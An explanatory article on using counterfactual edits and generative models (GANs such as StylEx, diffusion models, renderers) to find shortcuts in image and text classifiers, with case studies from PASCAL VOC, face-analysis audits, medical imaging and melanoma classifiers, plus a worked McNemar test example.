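# Generative counterfactuals and synthetic stress tests for finding hidden shortcuts in trained models

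## What does changing one attribute at a time test?

Counterfactual testing is a way to find out what a trained model's outputs depend on. A tester takes an input, such as a photograph, a chest X-ray or a job application, makes a second version that differs in one attribute, runs the model on both and compares the outputs. An *attribute* is any property of an input that someone can name and vary, such as the background of a picture, the make of a scanner or the gender that a first name implies. The two versions form a *counterfactual pair*. A *synthetic stress test* is a set of generated or edited inputs used to measure how a model behaves under a chosen change. The altered version comes from a *generator*, which may be an image model, a language model that rewrites text, or a rendering engine like those used in video games.

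Most of this work aims to find *shortcuts*. A shortcut is a cue that the model relies on and that predicts the label in the training data, but is not what the task is about.

### The tag on the horse pictures

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs, gathered automatically from the photo site Flickr, that researchers long used to compare image classifiers. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that its horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) found the watermark on about a fifth of them and showed that one of the two classifiers it examined was using it. That classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises small patches of an image as one long list of numbers and draws a linear boundary between classes.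 Removing the watermark from a horse picture sharply lowered the model's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the watermark hardly changed the output of the other classifier, a deep neural network.

(The "Clever Hans" of the title was himself a horse, who apparently understood human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how he failed once he could not see the questioner's face, which is a one-attribute test in its own right.)

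The scores did not reveal that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag. Its average precision on horses, which measures how well it ranked true horse pictures above the rest, was 80.45 out of 100, compared with 81.60 for the network. Horses were its fourth-best class of twenty, and its mean across all twenty was 59.99. Anyone reading the results table would have concluded that the model recognized horses well.

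Testers usually train a model on part of a collection and score it on the rest. But the test pictures came through the same crawl from the same photographers, so the tag appears on horse pictures there too, and a model that detects the tag is marked correct. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the validation split, which developers use to choose between candidate models, often has the same flaw.

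Text collections have this problem too. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) analyzed a popular set of real and fake news articles in which every real article came from a single news agency. The agency's name appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Deleting the name, the topic labels and duplicate articles lowered a simple word-counting classifier's F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1) only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, because the agency's house style remained. A small neural language model reached 0.9993 on held-out articles. On an independently built set of political claims, the trained models scored 0.54 to 0.57 at ranking true claims against false ones, where guessing gives 0.5.

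Alavi (2026) explains in *Peel, Don't Whack* that two causal accounts can fit a dataset equally well but disagree about which feature will still predict the label elsewhere. Studying the same data more closely generally cannot show which account is right. If every horse picture had a tag and no other picture did, no statistic of the collection could distinguish "horse" from "tag". To tell them apart, someone has to use outside knowledge or change something and observe the effect.

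### Two procedures that share a name

The word "counterfactual" covers two procedures, and they support different conclusions.

In one kind of test, the tester picks the attribute first. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, illustrates this with an experiment on people. Moss-Racusin and colleagues sent university faculty applications for a laboratory manager's job that were identical except for the name, John or Jennifer, and the faculty favoured John. The experimenters chose to vary the name and measured how the faculty responded, so finding no difference would also have been a result.

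In the other, nobody names an attribute. A program searches for the smallest change that alters the output, and whatever it comes back with is a *counterfactual explanation*. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) introduced the idea for automated decisions, as a statement of the closest possible world in which the person would have received a different score. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) gives the usual formula. For an input x and a desired output y\*, find the x′ that

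minimises d(x′, x) subject to f(x′) = y\*,

where f is the classifier and d is some measure of distance.

This search continues until the output changes, so the evidence is what had to change in the input, not the changed output itself. A person must also be able to see that change. *Explaining in Style* (2021) rules out two easy solutions for these reasons. Replacing a cat picture with an arbitrary dog picture flips the classifier's answer but changes everything at once. An adversarial example, a slight alteration computed to push the classifier into the wrong class, flips the answer through a change that people usually cannot interpret.

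The two procedures work well in sequence. A search can suggest an attribute nobody had thought of, and a test on fresh inputs can then measure how much that attribute matters.

### The attribute effect

For the measuring procedure the basic quantity is the *attribute effect*, the average change in the model's output when one attribute changes and everything else stays fixed:

attribute effect = E[f(x with a = 1)] − E[f(x with a = 0)]

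Here f(x) is the model's output, for instance its probability for "horse", a is the attribute (1 for present, 0 for absent), and E is an average over inputs. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines this quantity and calls it the causal concept effect. It is equivalent to the average treatment effect in a medical trial, with the edit as the treatment and the model as the patient. The model can be run on both versions of the same input, whereas a trial patient usually gets either the drug or the placebo.

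Comparing a model's average output on real inputs with and without an attribute, instead of editing the inputs, can show an effect that the attribute doesn't have if it is correlated with a feature the model uses. Goyal and colleagues generated pictures of a single red or green bar and trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one version of the data, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red. Recolouring the bars did not change the network's answers, so the true effect of colour was 0.00, but comparing the red pictures with the green ones gave an estimate of 0.21.

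That figure comes almost entirely from the dataset. With equally many bars of each kind, 60 of every 100 red bars are horizontal and 40 of every 100 green ones, so a network that judges orientation perfectly and ignores colour will still answer "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often on red than on green. When Goyal and colleagues increased the imbalance to 99% against 1%, the network did learn to use colour. The true effect was 0.58, while comparing the piles gave 1.00.

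Models trained on the same data can also differ in which of its regularities they use. MNLI is a large set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" in this dataset, with an odds ratio of 2.86. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested two language models trained on MNLI by editing cues of this kind out of the sentences. They confirmed reliance on nine of ten candidate cues in BERT and on six in RoBERTa, which did not use cues for "contradiction" that BERT used.

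### A worked example

In an invented example, a model labels job applications "yes" (interview) or "no". A tester has 200 applications, each in two versions that are identical except that one mentions a rowing club. The model labels 100 of the versions without the club "yes". Adding the club flips 24 decisions to "yes" and 8 to "no", which brings the number of "yes" labels to 116. The attribute effect is (24 − 8)/200 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

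Some flips would turn up even if the club meant nothing, because any edit can jog a borderline case. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 for paired yes-or-no data, checks whether the flips lean one way more than luck would explain. It ignores the 168 pairs in which nothing changed and treats the other 32 as coin tosses, so that without an effect about 16 should go each way. The statistic is the squared difference of the two counts divided by their sum:

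(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 256/32 = 8

Luck alone would produce a value this large with a probability p of about 0.005, going by the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. (With fewer than about 25 flips that approximation gets rough, and an exact coin-toss calculation is safer. Here the exact figure is 0.007.)

Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the tester had compared two unrelated groups of 200 applicants, with 100 acceptances in one and 116 in the other, p would have been about 0.11, because ordinary differences between applicants would have obscured the effect.

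Changes in opposite directions also cancel in the average. In this example, the edit changed 32 of 200 decisions, or 16%, which is twice the net effect. If 16 decisions had changed in each direction, the attribute effect and McNemar's statistic would both be zero, even though just as many applicants would have received a different answer. A careful tester therefore reports the number of changes in each direction.

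### What has to hold before the attribute gets the blame

A small p-value deals with luck and nothing else. To credit the flips to the rowing club, the tester needs three conditions.

- The edit changes the target attribute. If the rewriter left the club out of half the applications, the measured effect will come out too small.
- The edit changes nothing else that matters. A rewriter that adds the club and polishes the prose on the way has tested both at once, and some generators habitually change certain attributes together (*entanglement*).
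- The result is still a plausible input. A model may respond to an *off-manifold input*, one unlike anything in the real data, for that reason alone.

The second condition causes most of the difficulty. Alavi calls an edit a "false accept" if it passes an automatic check even though it changed the content that determines the label. Goyal and colleagues add that some attributes cannot change alone even in principle, for example when two are mutually exclusive.

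Their bar pictures also show how much the choice of generator can change the result. For the network whose true colour effect was 0.58, they made pairs with a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. The estimate was 0.59 when the autoencoder made both pictures in each pair, but fell to 0.30 for the same network and attribute when it made only the altered picture, which was then compared with the real one.

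### When a response is a shortcut

If the conditions hold and the output changes, the tester knows that the model uses the attribute. Whether it should is a separate judgement about the task, which more precise measurements of the model can't settle. A classifier may reasonably become less confident that an animal is a cat when its pupils are larger, since pupils are part of the animal, but it shouldn't rely on a copyright tag to recognize a horse.

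For many attributes, whether they count as shortcuts depends partly on where the model will be used. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the same Fisher vector model also recognised horses by the wooden hurdles used in show-jumping. Hurdles appear near horses in the world as well as in PASCAL VOC, so they are decent evidence for sorting a sports archive, but relying on them is a liability in a system that has to spot a loose horse on a road. A tester ought to say which use they have in mind.

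### What makes the altered inputs

A *renderer* draws a picture from an explicit description of a scene that lists the objects, their positions, the lights and the camera. Changing one entry in the description changes only that attribute and its physical consequences, such as shadows. But the pictures are only as realistic as the shapes and materials that someone has built.

A *language-model rewriter* receives a text and an instruction, such as to remove a negation while keeping the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava used one language model to write the edits, a short program to confirm that the cue was gone, and a second language model to judge whether the meaning was unchanged. Rejected edits went back to the first model with comments.

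A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from pictures a little at a time. It can then generate a new picture from pure noise, often guided by a text description. A common way to edit a photograph is to add some noise to it and have the model remove the noise using a different description, which changes details but keeps the broad layout.

A *causal generative model* includes a diagram of which attributes cause which others. To make a face older, the model infers what is particular to that face, sets the age to the new value, and recomputes whatever depends on age, such as grey hair. The original and edited faces therefore differ by design in both age and hair, and the measured effect includes both changes.

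A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. One turns a list of numbers into a picture, and the other learns to distinguish such pictures from real photographs. After training, the numbers serve as coordinates in a *latent space*, and changing one of them can alter a single visible property, such as whether a mouth is open. Editing a real photograph requires a third network, an encoder, which finds the coordinates from which the GAN can rebuild the photograph.

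## How can a GAN find attributes that nobody thought to name?

Early GAN-based audits required someone to name the attribute first. The tester picked one, such as heavy makeup, found a direction in the latent space that added it to faces, and watched how a classifier's output changed as a face moved in that direction. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) tested a smile detector this way in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*. They took the latent coordinates of 800 celebrity faces with heavy makeup and 800 without, fitted a flat boundary between the two groups, and used the direction perpendicular to it. Moving faces along this and several other directions changed the smile detector's output, even though the mouths stayed nearly the same.

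Moving a face along the makeup direction sometimes also added or removed a beard or changed the hair, because these traits were linked in the GAN's training photographs. Denton and colleagues inspected the images themselves and left a large test with human raters for later work.

### Half a million ratings

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) audited classifiers that label a face as male or female. They generated 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN design known for realistic faces, and paid crowd workers to rate them for skin colour, hair length, age, apparent gender and other attributes. They then fitted a linear model for each attribute to find its direction in the latent space.

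These directions overlapped at first, so shortening the hair also made a face look more masculine. If the linear model for attribute k predicts n_k·z + b_k at latent position z, then moving a distance t along a direction v changes that prediction by t(n_k·v). To correct the overlap, Balakrishnan and colleagues chose for each attribute a direction whose dot product with n_k is zero for every *other* attribute k. A step along it doesn't change the predictions for the other attributes, and it leaves the attributes themselves unchanged to the extent that the linear models are accurate.

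Balakrishnan and colleagues then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, with one face for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. Workers rated these pictures too. The two rounds produced about 520,000 ratings at 1.2 cents each, or roughly $6,200. When a rating disagreed with the intended edit, they used the rating. In one set, for example, the generator was supposed to produce a woman, but the raters saw a man. After they discarded faces that looked fake, ambiguous or underage, 5,335 remained.

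The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark consists of photographs of members of parliament from Scandinavian and African countries. Commercial systems tested on it in 2017 made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on anyone else, and so did the two classifiers that Balakrishnan and colleagues trained. On the generated faces, however, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors once a regression accounted for the other attributes, while gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age all mattered. Errors were especially common on women with short hair. Almost no light-skinned woman in the benchmark has short hair, so comparing dark-skinned with light-skinned women in the benchmark also compares short hair with long.

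The original finding still holds, since dark-skinned women in those portraits did get worse results, whatever the reason. But the remedy would now be to add more training pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, rather than more pictures of dark-skinned women in general.

There is also a specific reason to be careful about the null result for skin colour. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed this only after the ratings were in, and nobody had rated earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them. A classifier that takes earrings as a sign of a woman would do unusually well on exactly the group in question. (The generator also tended to give men beards along with longer hair, but facial hair was on the raters' list.)

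Later audits tested other systems. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) covers systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person, and *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) covers CLIP, which scores how well a picture fits a text. In all of these audits, the testers chose the attributes.

### StyleSpace

StyleGAN2 first converts its random input, z, into a list of 512 numbers, w. Each layer of the generator then converts w into its own set of *style* numbers. Each style number controls the strength of one feature map, a grid that records where some visual pattern occurs in the picture. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) studies all the style numbers together as a single latent space, called StyleSpace. A generator for pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 9,088 style numbers.

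Each number in w affects a whole layer of feature maps, whereas a style number affects only one map, so we might expect cleaner edits from StyleSpace. Wu and colleagues tested this by generating 500,000 faces, labeling them with ready-made classifiers, and scoring how close each coordinate came to controlling only one attribute, with 1 as the maximum. The scores were 0.31 for the input z, 0.54 for w and 0.75 for StyleSpace. They also found 1,871 coordinates that consistently changed one region of the picture. Separate coordinates controlled whether the ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring.

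A trained generator comes with thousands of candidate attributes that nobody had to name. But most of them will be irrelevant to any given classifier, and the generator may lack the relevant ones.

### Training the generator around the classifier

*Explaining in Style* introduced StylEx, a method that deals with both problems. StylEx trains a new StyleGAN2 with the classifier in the training loop, then searches the resulting StyleSpace for coordinates that change the classifier's output.

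During training, an encoder E converts a real image x into the intermediate list w. StylEx appends the classifier's output on that image, C(x), and the generator G has to rebuild the image from the two together. Call the rebuilt image x′. The classifier itself never changes. The encoder and generator learn to minimise a sum of four terms:

Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

- L_adv is the usual GAN term, which is low when a discriminator network cannot tell x′ from a real image.
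- L_reg is a smoothness term that StyleGAN2 already had.
- L_rec measures how far x′ is from x, in pixels, in a measure of perceived similarity, and in the coordinates that the encoder assigns to each.
- L_cls is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)], which measures how far the classifier's output on the rebuilt image is from its output on the original.

For probabilities p and q over the classes, D_KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p ln(p/q). Suppose the classifier gives a retinal photograph a 90% probability of disease. If the rebuilt version gets 80%, the penalty is about 0.04, but if it gets 10%, the penalty is about 1.76. A lesion of a few dozen pixels hardly affects the reconstruction term, so without L_cls a generator could leave it out and barely increase the total loss. Adding L_cls makes the loss rise sharply when the lesion is left out, if the classifier depends on it.

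### The AttFind search

The search procedure, AttFind, looks for coordinates that, when changed, move the classifier's output towards a chosen class, such as "dog". It starts with a set of images that the classifier does not label as dogs.

1. For every image and every style coordinate, generate one version with the coordinate raised and one with it lowered, and record how much each changes the classifier's score for "dog".
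2. Average these changes over the images, separately for raising and lowering.
3. Discard any coordinate for which raising and lowering both increase the average score.
4. Pick the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase, and add it to the list of attributes.
5. Remove the images on which this one edit had a large effect, and repeat with the rest until no images remain or the list is full.

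Without the removal in step 5, the search could return several coordinates that all work on the same easy images.

Step 3 guards against off-manifold inputs. If wider pupils make a cat look more like a dog to the classifier, narrower pupils should make it look less like one. When both changes favour "dog", the classifier is more likely reacting to damage caused by pushing the coordinate too far in either direction. A later paper on StylEx gives this reason for a similar filter. The rule can also discard real effects. If a classifier had learned to call an X-ray abnormal whenever it was unusually dark or unusually bright, the rule would throw out the brightness coordinate.

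What comes back is a coordinate, not a word. Someone still has to look at the edited pictures and decide what changed.

### Could people see the attributes, and did they matter?

*Explaining in Style* tested whether people can recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute changing, then picked which of two more animations showed the same attribute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With StylEx, they were right 96% of the time for a classifier of perceived gender, 98% for perceived age and 93% for cats against dogs. With a standard StyleGAN2 whose coordinates were selected by Wu and colleagues' method, they were right 78%, 85% and 65% of the time. On pictures of healthy and sick leaves, the two methods scored about the same, at 92% and 91%. When other participants described the changes in their own words, all of them used the word "glasses" for the age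 classifier's top attribute.

The other main test was whether changing up to ten attributes could flip the classifier's decision. This table gives the share of 1,000 images for which it could.

| Classifier | Full StylEx | AttFind on a standard GAN | StyleSpace baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
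| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

On faces, nearly all of the improvement over the baseline comes from the search, and training with the classifier adds less than one percentage point. Glasses and beards are large and common, and any decent face generator can draw them. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes flips the classifier's decision on only a quarter of the images, and it takes forty to flip 94%. The top ten attributes are therefore a small part of what that classifier uses.

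The retinal classifier detects diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The standard GAN, trained on the same photographs without the classifier, produced only retinas that looked healthy. AttFind then tried every coordinate and could not change the classifier's decision on any image, because none of the coordinates drew the disease. A tester with only that generator might have seen its realistic pictures and wrongly concluded that the classifier didn't respond to any visible attribute. A search that finds nothing is evidence about the classifier only once someone has shown that the generator can draw the relevant detail.

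The 100% needs a separate check because L_cls depends only on the classifier's output, so a generator could in principle satisfy it with adversarial changes. The user study is good evidence against this for faces, animals and leaves, but it did not include retinas. For retinas, the evidence is that the top attributes matched known signs of the disease.

van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, found StylEx hard to reproduce because of its long training time and gaps in the published description. Another group, whose reproduction has the same title, had to rewrite the method because the training code was missing.

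### Eyeliner, collarbones and a panel of experts

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), including several members of the same Google team, then applied StylEx to medicine in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They trained eight classifiers. Three detected cataract, poor blood-sugar control and low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye, three predicted smoking, high blood pressure and sex from photographs of the retina, and two predicted abnormality and race from chest X-rays.

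This version of the search began with 5,952 style coordinates. The researchers dropped 2,048 from the generator's first two layers, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes. They moved each of the rest up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images, producing nearly eight million edited images per classifier. They kept a coordinate if it often changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15 and passed the test for consistent direction. This left 42 attributes across the eight classifiers.

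Some of the attributes were textbook signs. Spokes in the lens raised the predicted probability of cataract, widened retinal veins raised that of smoking, and an enlarged left ventricle raised that of an abnormal X-ray. These findings are reassuring about both the classifiers and the method, since it recovered signs that nobody had given it.

Others looked like bias in the data. Thicker, denser eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the classifier, which Lang and colleagues had also trained to predict sex, shifted towards "female" with the same edit. Darker X-rays were more likely to get the label "abnormal". Portable machines, which hospitals use at the bedside for the sickest patients, vary more in exposure, so the classifier may have learned something about where the X-ray took place. (The paper's abstract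 calls this underexposure, but a dark X-ray is an overexposed one.)

To interpret the attributes, Lang and colleagues assembled a panel of clinicians, machine-learning engineers, epidemiologists and other social and technical researchers. A clinician first described the change in each set of animations. The social and technical researchers added their own readings, and everyone reviewed all the notes independently. The panel then met and recorded every explanation that remained plausible. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), a summary with the same title, lists the panel's four categories: known associations, known associations that could warrant further statistical examination, new associations, and those with a strong likelihood of confounding or other bias.

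The panel was most useful where the obvious explanation was wrong. A thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring around the iris that comes with age, lowered the predicted probability of poor blood-sugar control. The clinicians had expected it to raise the probability, because the blood measure of sugar control tends to rise with age. Researchers who knew the dataset pointed out that it came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remain are relatively healthy. Plots of the data supported this.

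For the race classifier, a higher collarbone position lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black. Collarbones appear higher in the front-to-back view usually taken with bedside machines, and that view made up 75.9% of the X-rays of White patients in the dataset but 68.9% of those of Black patients. This difference matches the direction of the effect, but it is small. A model given only the view would reach an AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of about 0.53. The classifier reached 0.96, so the view can be at most a minor part of how it works. More visible bones raised the predicted probability that the patient was Black, but the panel declined to attribute this to biology because the data contained nothing on nutrition or environment.

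The panel had time to discuss only 15 of the 42 attributes in detail. One expert in each field chose them, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. That criterion is sensible for finding new medical signs but risky for finding shortcuts, which need not be plausible. The experts did choose eyeliner, but they might have passed over something stranger.

Lang and colleagues are clear that their explanations are hypotheses. The edits show that the classifier's output changes with the eyeliner coordinate, but they don't show why the association is in the data. For eyeliner, the panel suggested repeating the analysis on one sex at a time, which would be a direct test. (A separate group also paired a generator with physicians to examine skin-cancer classifiers.)

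### GANs in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use GANs for this purpose, although they now use diffusion models for much of the work. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* uses diffusion models to make counterfactual retinal images, and *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* does the same for tissue slides. StyleGAN is best suited to standardised pictures, and Lang and colleagues warn that it can perform poorly when backgrounds, poses and distances vary. Each of their generators also took eight days to train on four of Google's specialised chips.

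Researchers still publish papers that use GANs. Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, uses them to mark signs of tuberculosis and brain tumours. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, search the latent spaces of StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3. They show that following the classifier's score through such a space can lead to an adversarial example even when the image stays realistic. To avoid this, they start with a path between the input and a real example of the target class, and measure distance along it with vision models trained to resist adversarial changes.

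Speed is one reason to stay with GANs, especially for a search that needs millions of edits. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, accept that diffusion models produce the most realistic counterfactuals but chose StyleGAN2, which edits an image in 0.25 seconds in their system. Unlike StylEx, their method keeps the classifier out of the editing, because a classifier's own biases can steer the edits. Their generator learns what distinguishes two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours, and swaps only that. The edited images show how the two sets differ, so a tester looking for a shortcut in a particular model still has to run that model on them.

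## What did counterfactual images reveal about skin-cancer classifiers?

Lang and colleagues studied classifiers they had trained themselves, while DeGrave, Cai and colleagues studied five that other people had designed, including two publicly available phone apps. The classifiers' task was to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless growths that look like it, such as moles. The team posted its paper in May 2023 as *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published it that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

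The five classifiers were:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of an academic classifier from 2017 whose developers had reported "dermatologist-level" performance.
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier. A later version has approval for use in Europe, but its developers declined to share it.
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), the two phone apps. DeGrave and colleagues extracted the networks from the Android installation files.
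- SIIM-ISIC, a reduced copy of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. The winner combined 90 networks, and DeGrave and colleagues retrained a version with three.

The researchers used images from two collections. The 20,260 from ISIC 2019 were taken with a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. The 889 from Fitzpatrick17k are ordinary clinical photographs and cover a wider range of skin tones. The researchers also tested the five classifiers on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, which became public only after they had obtained the classifiers, and none performed satisfactorily.

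Before turning to counterfactuals, the researchers tried three kinds of saliency map, which highlight the regions of a picture that most affect the output. The maps suggested, though not in every case, that a classifier was focusing on the lesion and little else. A lesion's colour, texture and pigment pattern all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting those pixels doesn't show which of these features matters.

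### A dial for the classifier's output

DeGrave and colleagues adapted a method from *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019). Like StylEx, that earlier method trains a GAN around a fixed classifier. Its generator has a single control, the score the classifier should give, whereas StylEx produces many separate coordinates. The generator redraws a photograph to match the target score, changing as many attributes as necessary.

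DeGrave and colleagues divided the classifier's output into ten bins, with targets of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The generator learns to minimise

Loss = L_GAN + 3 L_rec + L_f

- L_GAN is the usual GAN term.
- L_f does the job of L_cls in StylEx, but compares the classifier's output with the target score instead of with its output on the original.
- L_rec measures how well the generator can restore the original photograph, starting either from the photograph itself or from the altered version, when its target is the original score.

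L_rec stops the generator from drawing a different lesion, because it could not then reconstruct the original. Singla and colleagues gave this term a weight of 100, but DeGrave and colleagues lowered it to 3 because the changes were too faint to see at higher values.

Each of the ten generators, one for every combination of classifier and collection, took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

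### The red dot

The original method had a flaw that could produce false findings. Its discriminator also received the target bin and compared each generated picture with real pictures in that bin. This rewarded the generator for adding anything common among high-scoring photographs, even if it didn't affect the classifier's score. For instance, if melanoma patients in a collection tended to have wrinkled skin, wrinkles could appear in the "malignant" pictures just because of that correlation.

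DeGrave and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a red dot. They trained a classifier on ordinary skin pictures, then added a dot to the corner of every melanoma picture used to train the generator. The classifier's own training pictures had no dot, so it was unlikely to depend on one. The original method changed the dot anyway, and an auditor could have reported it as a shortcut. When the researchers stopped giving the discriminator the target bin, so that it compared generated pictures with real pictures of every kind, the generator no longer changed the dot.

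This is good evidence that the fix works for a small, isolated mark, but weaker evidence that it works for attributes that blend into each other. According to the preprint, the generators may still change skin tone and lighting together.

### Why compare two generated pictures?

The obvious way to read a counterfactual is to compare it with the original photograph. But a generator may also make changes that have nothing to do with the target score, such as losing fine hairs or shifting the tint. Call this common change s, and let b and m be the further changes that make photograph x score as benign or malignant. If the changes simply add up, then

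benign version = x + s + b

malignant version = x + s + m

The difference between the malignant version and the photograph is s + m, and a viewer can't tell which part affected the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues therefore generated two versions of each photograph, one at 0.05 and one at 0.95, and compared them with each other. The difference between these is m − b, because s cancels out. Goyal and colleagues' estimate for the coloured bars improved for a similar reason when the autoencoder generated both pictures in each pair.

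The subtraction doesn't remove a fault that appears only at one end of the scale. It also hides which version changed. If the benign version has more hair than the malignant one, the generator may have added hair to the benign version or removed it from the malignant one. The direction of the effect is the same in both cases.

### Two dermatologists and 960 pairs

People can miss changes in a generated picture. Singla and colleagues trained a smile classifier on faces in which everyone who smiled was a man. When their generator redrew faces for this classifier, a separate gender classifier detected a gender change in 12% of the faces made to smile and 35% of those made to stop. For a classifier trained on balanced data, the figures were 7% and 8%. Crowd workers shown the biased classifier's pictures had to say whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing, and chose "smile and gender"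 only 12.5% of the time. Singla and colleagues found the bias much easier to see next to the unbiased classifier's pictures, but a real auditor would not have those.

DeGrave and colleagues had two board-certified dermatologists, both co-authors of the paper, examine the image pairs. To pass an initial screen, the two pictures in a pair had to fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold and be free of artefacts that either dermatologist could see. A photograph stayed in the study only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. This left 92 clinical photographs, and the team took 100 dermoscopic ones to match, giving 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The screen makes the classifiers easier to compare but limits the findings to photographs that every generator could redraw without visible artefacts.

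The software shuffled the pairs from different classifiers and randomised which picture appeared on the left. For each pair, the dermatologists chose the picture that looked more like a melanoma. They then described every difference they could see in their own words and recorded which picture had more of each feature. After each dermatologist had assessed 100 pairs, the team grouped these descriptions into a standard list, which the dermatologists could still add to. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

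### What they saw

Darker pigmentation was the most common difference for every classifier on both collections, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It usually appeared in the malignant version, which matches how dermatologists read a lesion. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, that an edit aimed at pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 21 classifiers. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had never trained on. In those pairs, the dermatologists picked the "benign" version as the more likely melanoma more often than the "malignant" one.

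The table gives other differences that they noted often.

| Attribute | Version that usually had more of it |
|---|---|
| Number of colours in the lesion | Malignant |
| Irregular mesh of pigment in the lesion | Malignant, for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Malignant, most prominently for SIIM-ISIC |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant, in clinical photographs |
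| Net-like texture of the surrounding skin | Benign, for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Benign in dermoscopic pictures, sometimes malignant in clinical ones |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier |

The first three are signs that dermatologists also use. The classifiers differed more in how they responded to the surrounding skin, and the skin's attributes are more likely to be shortcuts. For example, Scanoma called one harmless lesion a melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked a prominent net-like texture. The pinkness often covered the whole picture evenly, as it would if the lighting or the camera's colour balance had changed. DeGrave and colleagues consider a dependence on colour balance almost certainly undesirable.

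Brown spots are harder to judge. The preprint groups them with attributes that the team could not find described as common diagnostic signs in the dermatological literature. The dissertation *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) includes a revised text of the paper. In the dissertation, DeGrave notes that the spots may be sun damage and cites later evidence that sun-damaged skin surrounds melanomas more often than harmless moles. A classifier that associates the spots with melanoma may therefore be using a real sign, though some of the five classifiers associated them with benign lesions instead.

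Using the same signs as dermatologists did not guarantee accuracy either. The signs Scanoma used matched the two dermatologists' most closely on both collections, but other classifiers performed better.

### Recolouring the real photographs

DeGrave and colleagues then tested colour directly, without a generator. They shifted the tint of all 20,260 ISIC pictures, using a colour system that separates tint from lightness, and ran the classifiers on the results. Making the pictures pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score and raised Scanoma's, consistent with the counterfactual pairs. Across all the tints they tried, the largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other ways of calculating the shift gave similar patterns.

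Digital cameras make much the same adjustment when they correct white balance, so the same mole could get a different score under different camera settings. But the test confirms only the finding about colour, because no available tool could reliably add an irregular pigment mesh, for example, without changing anything else.

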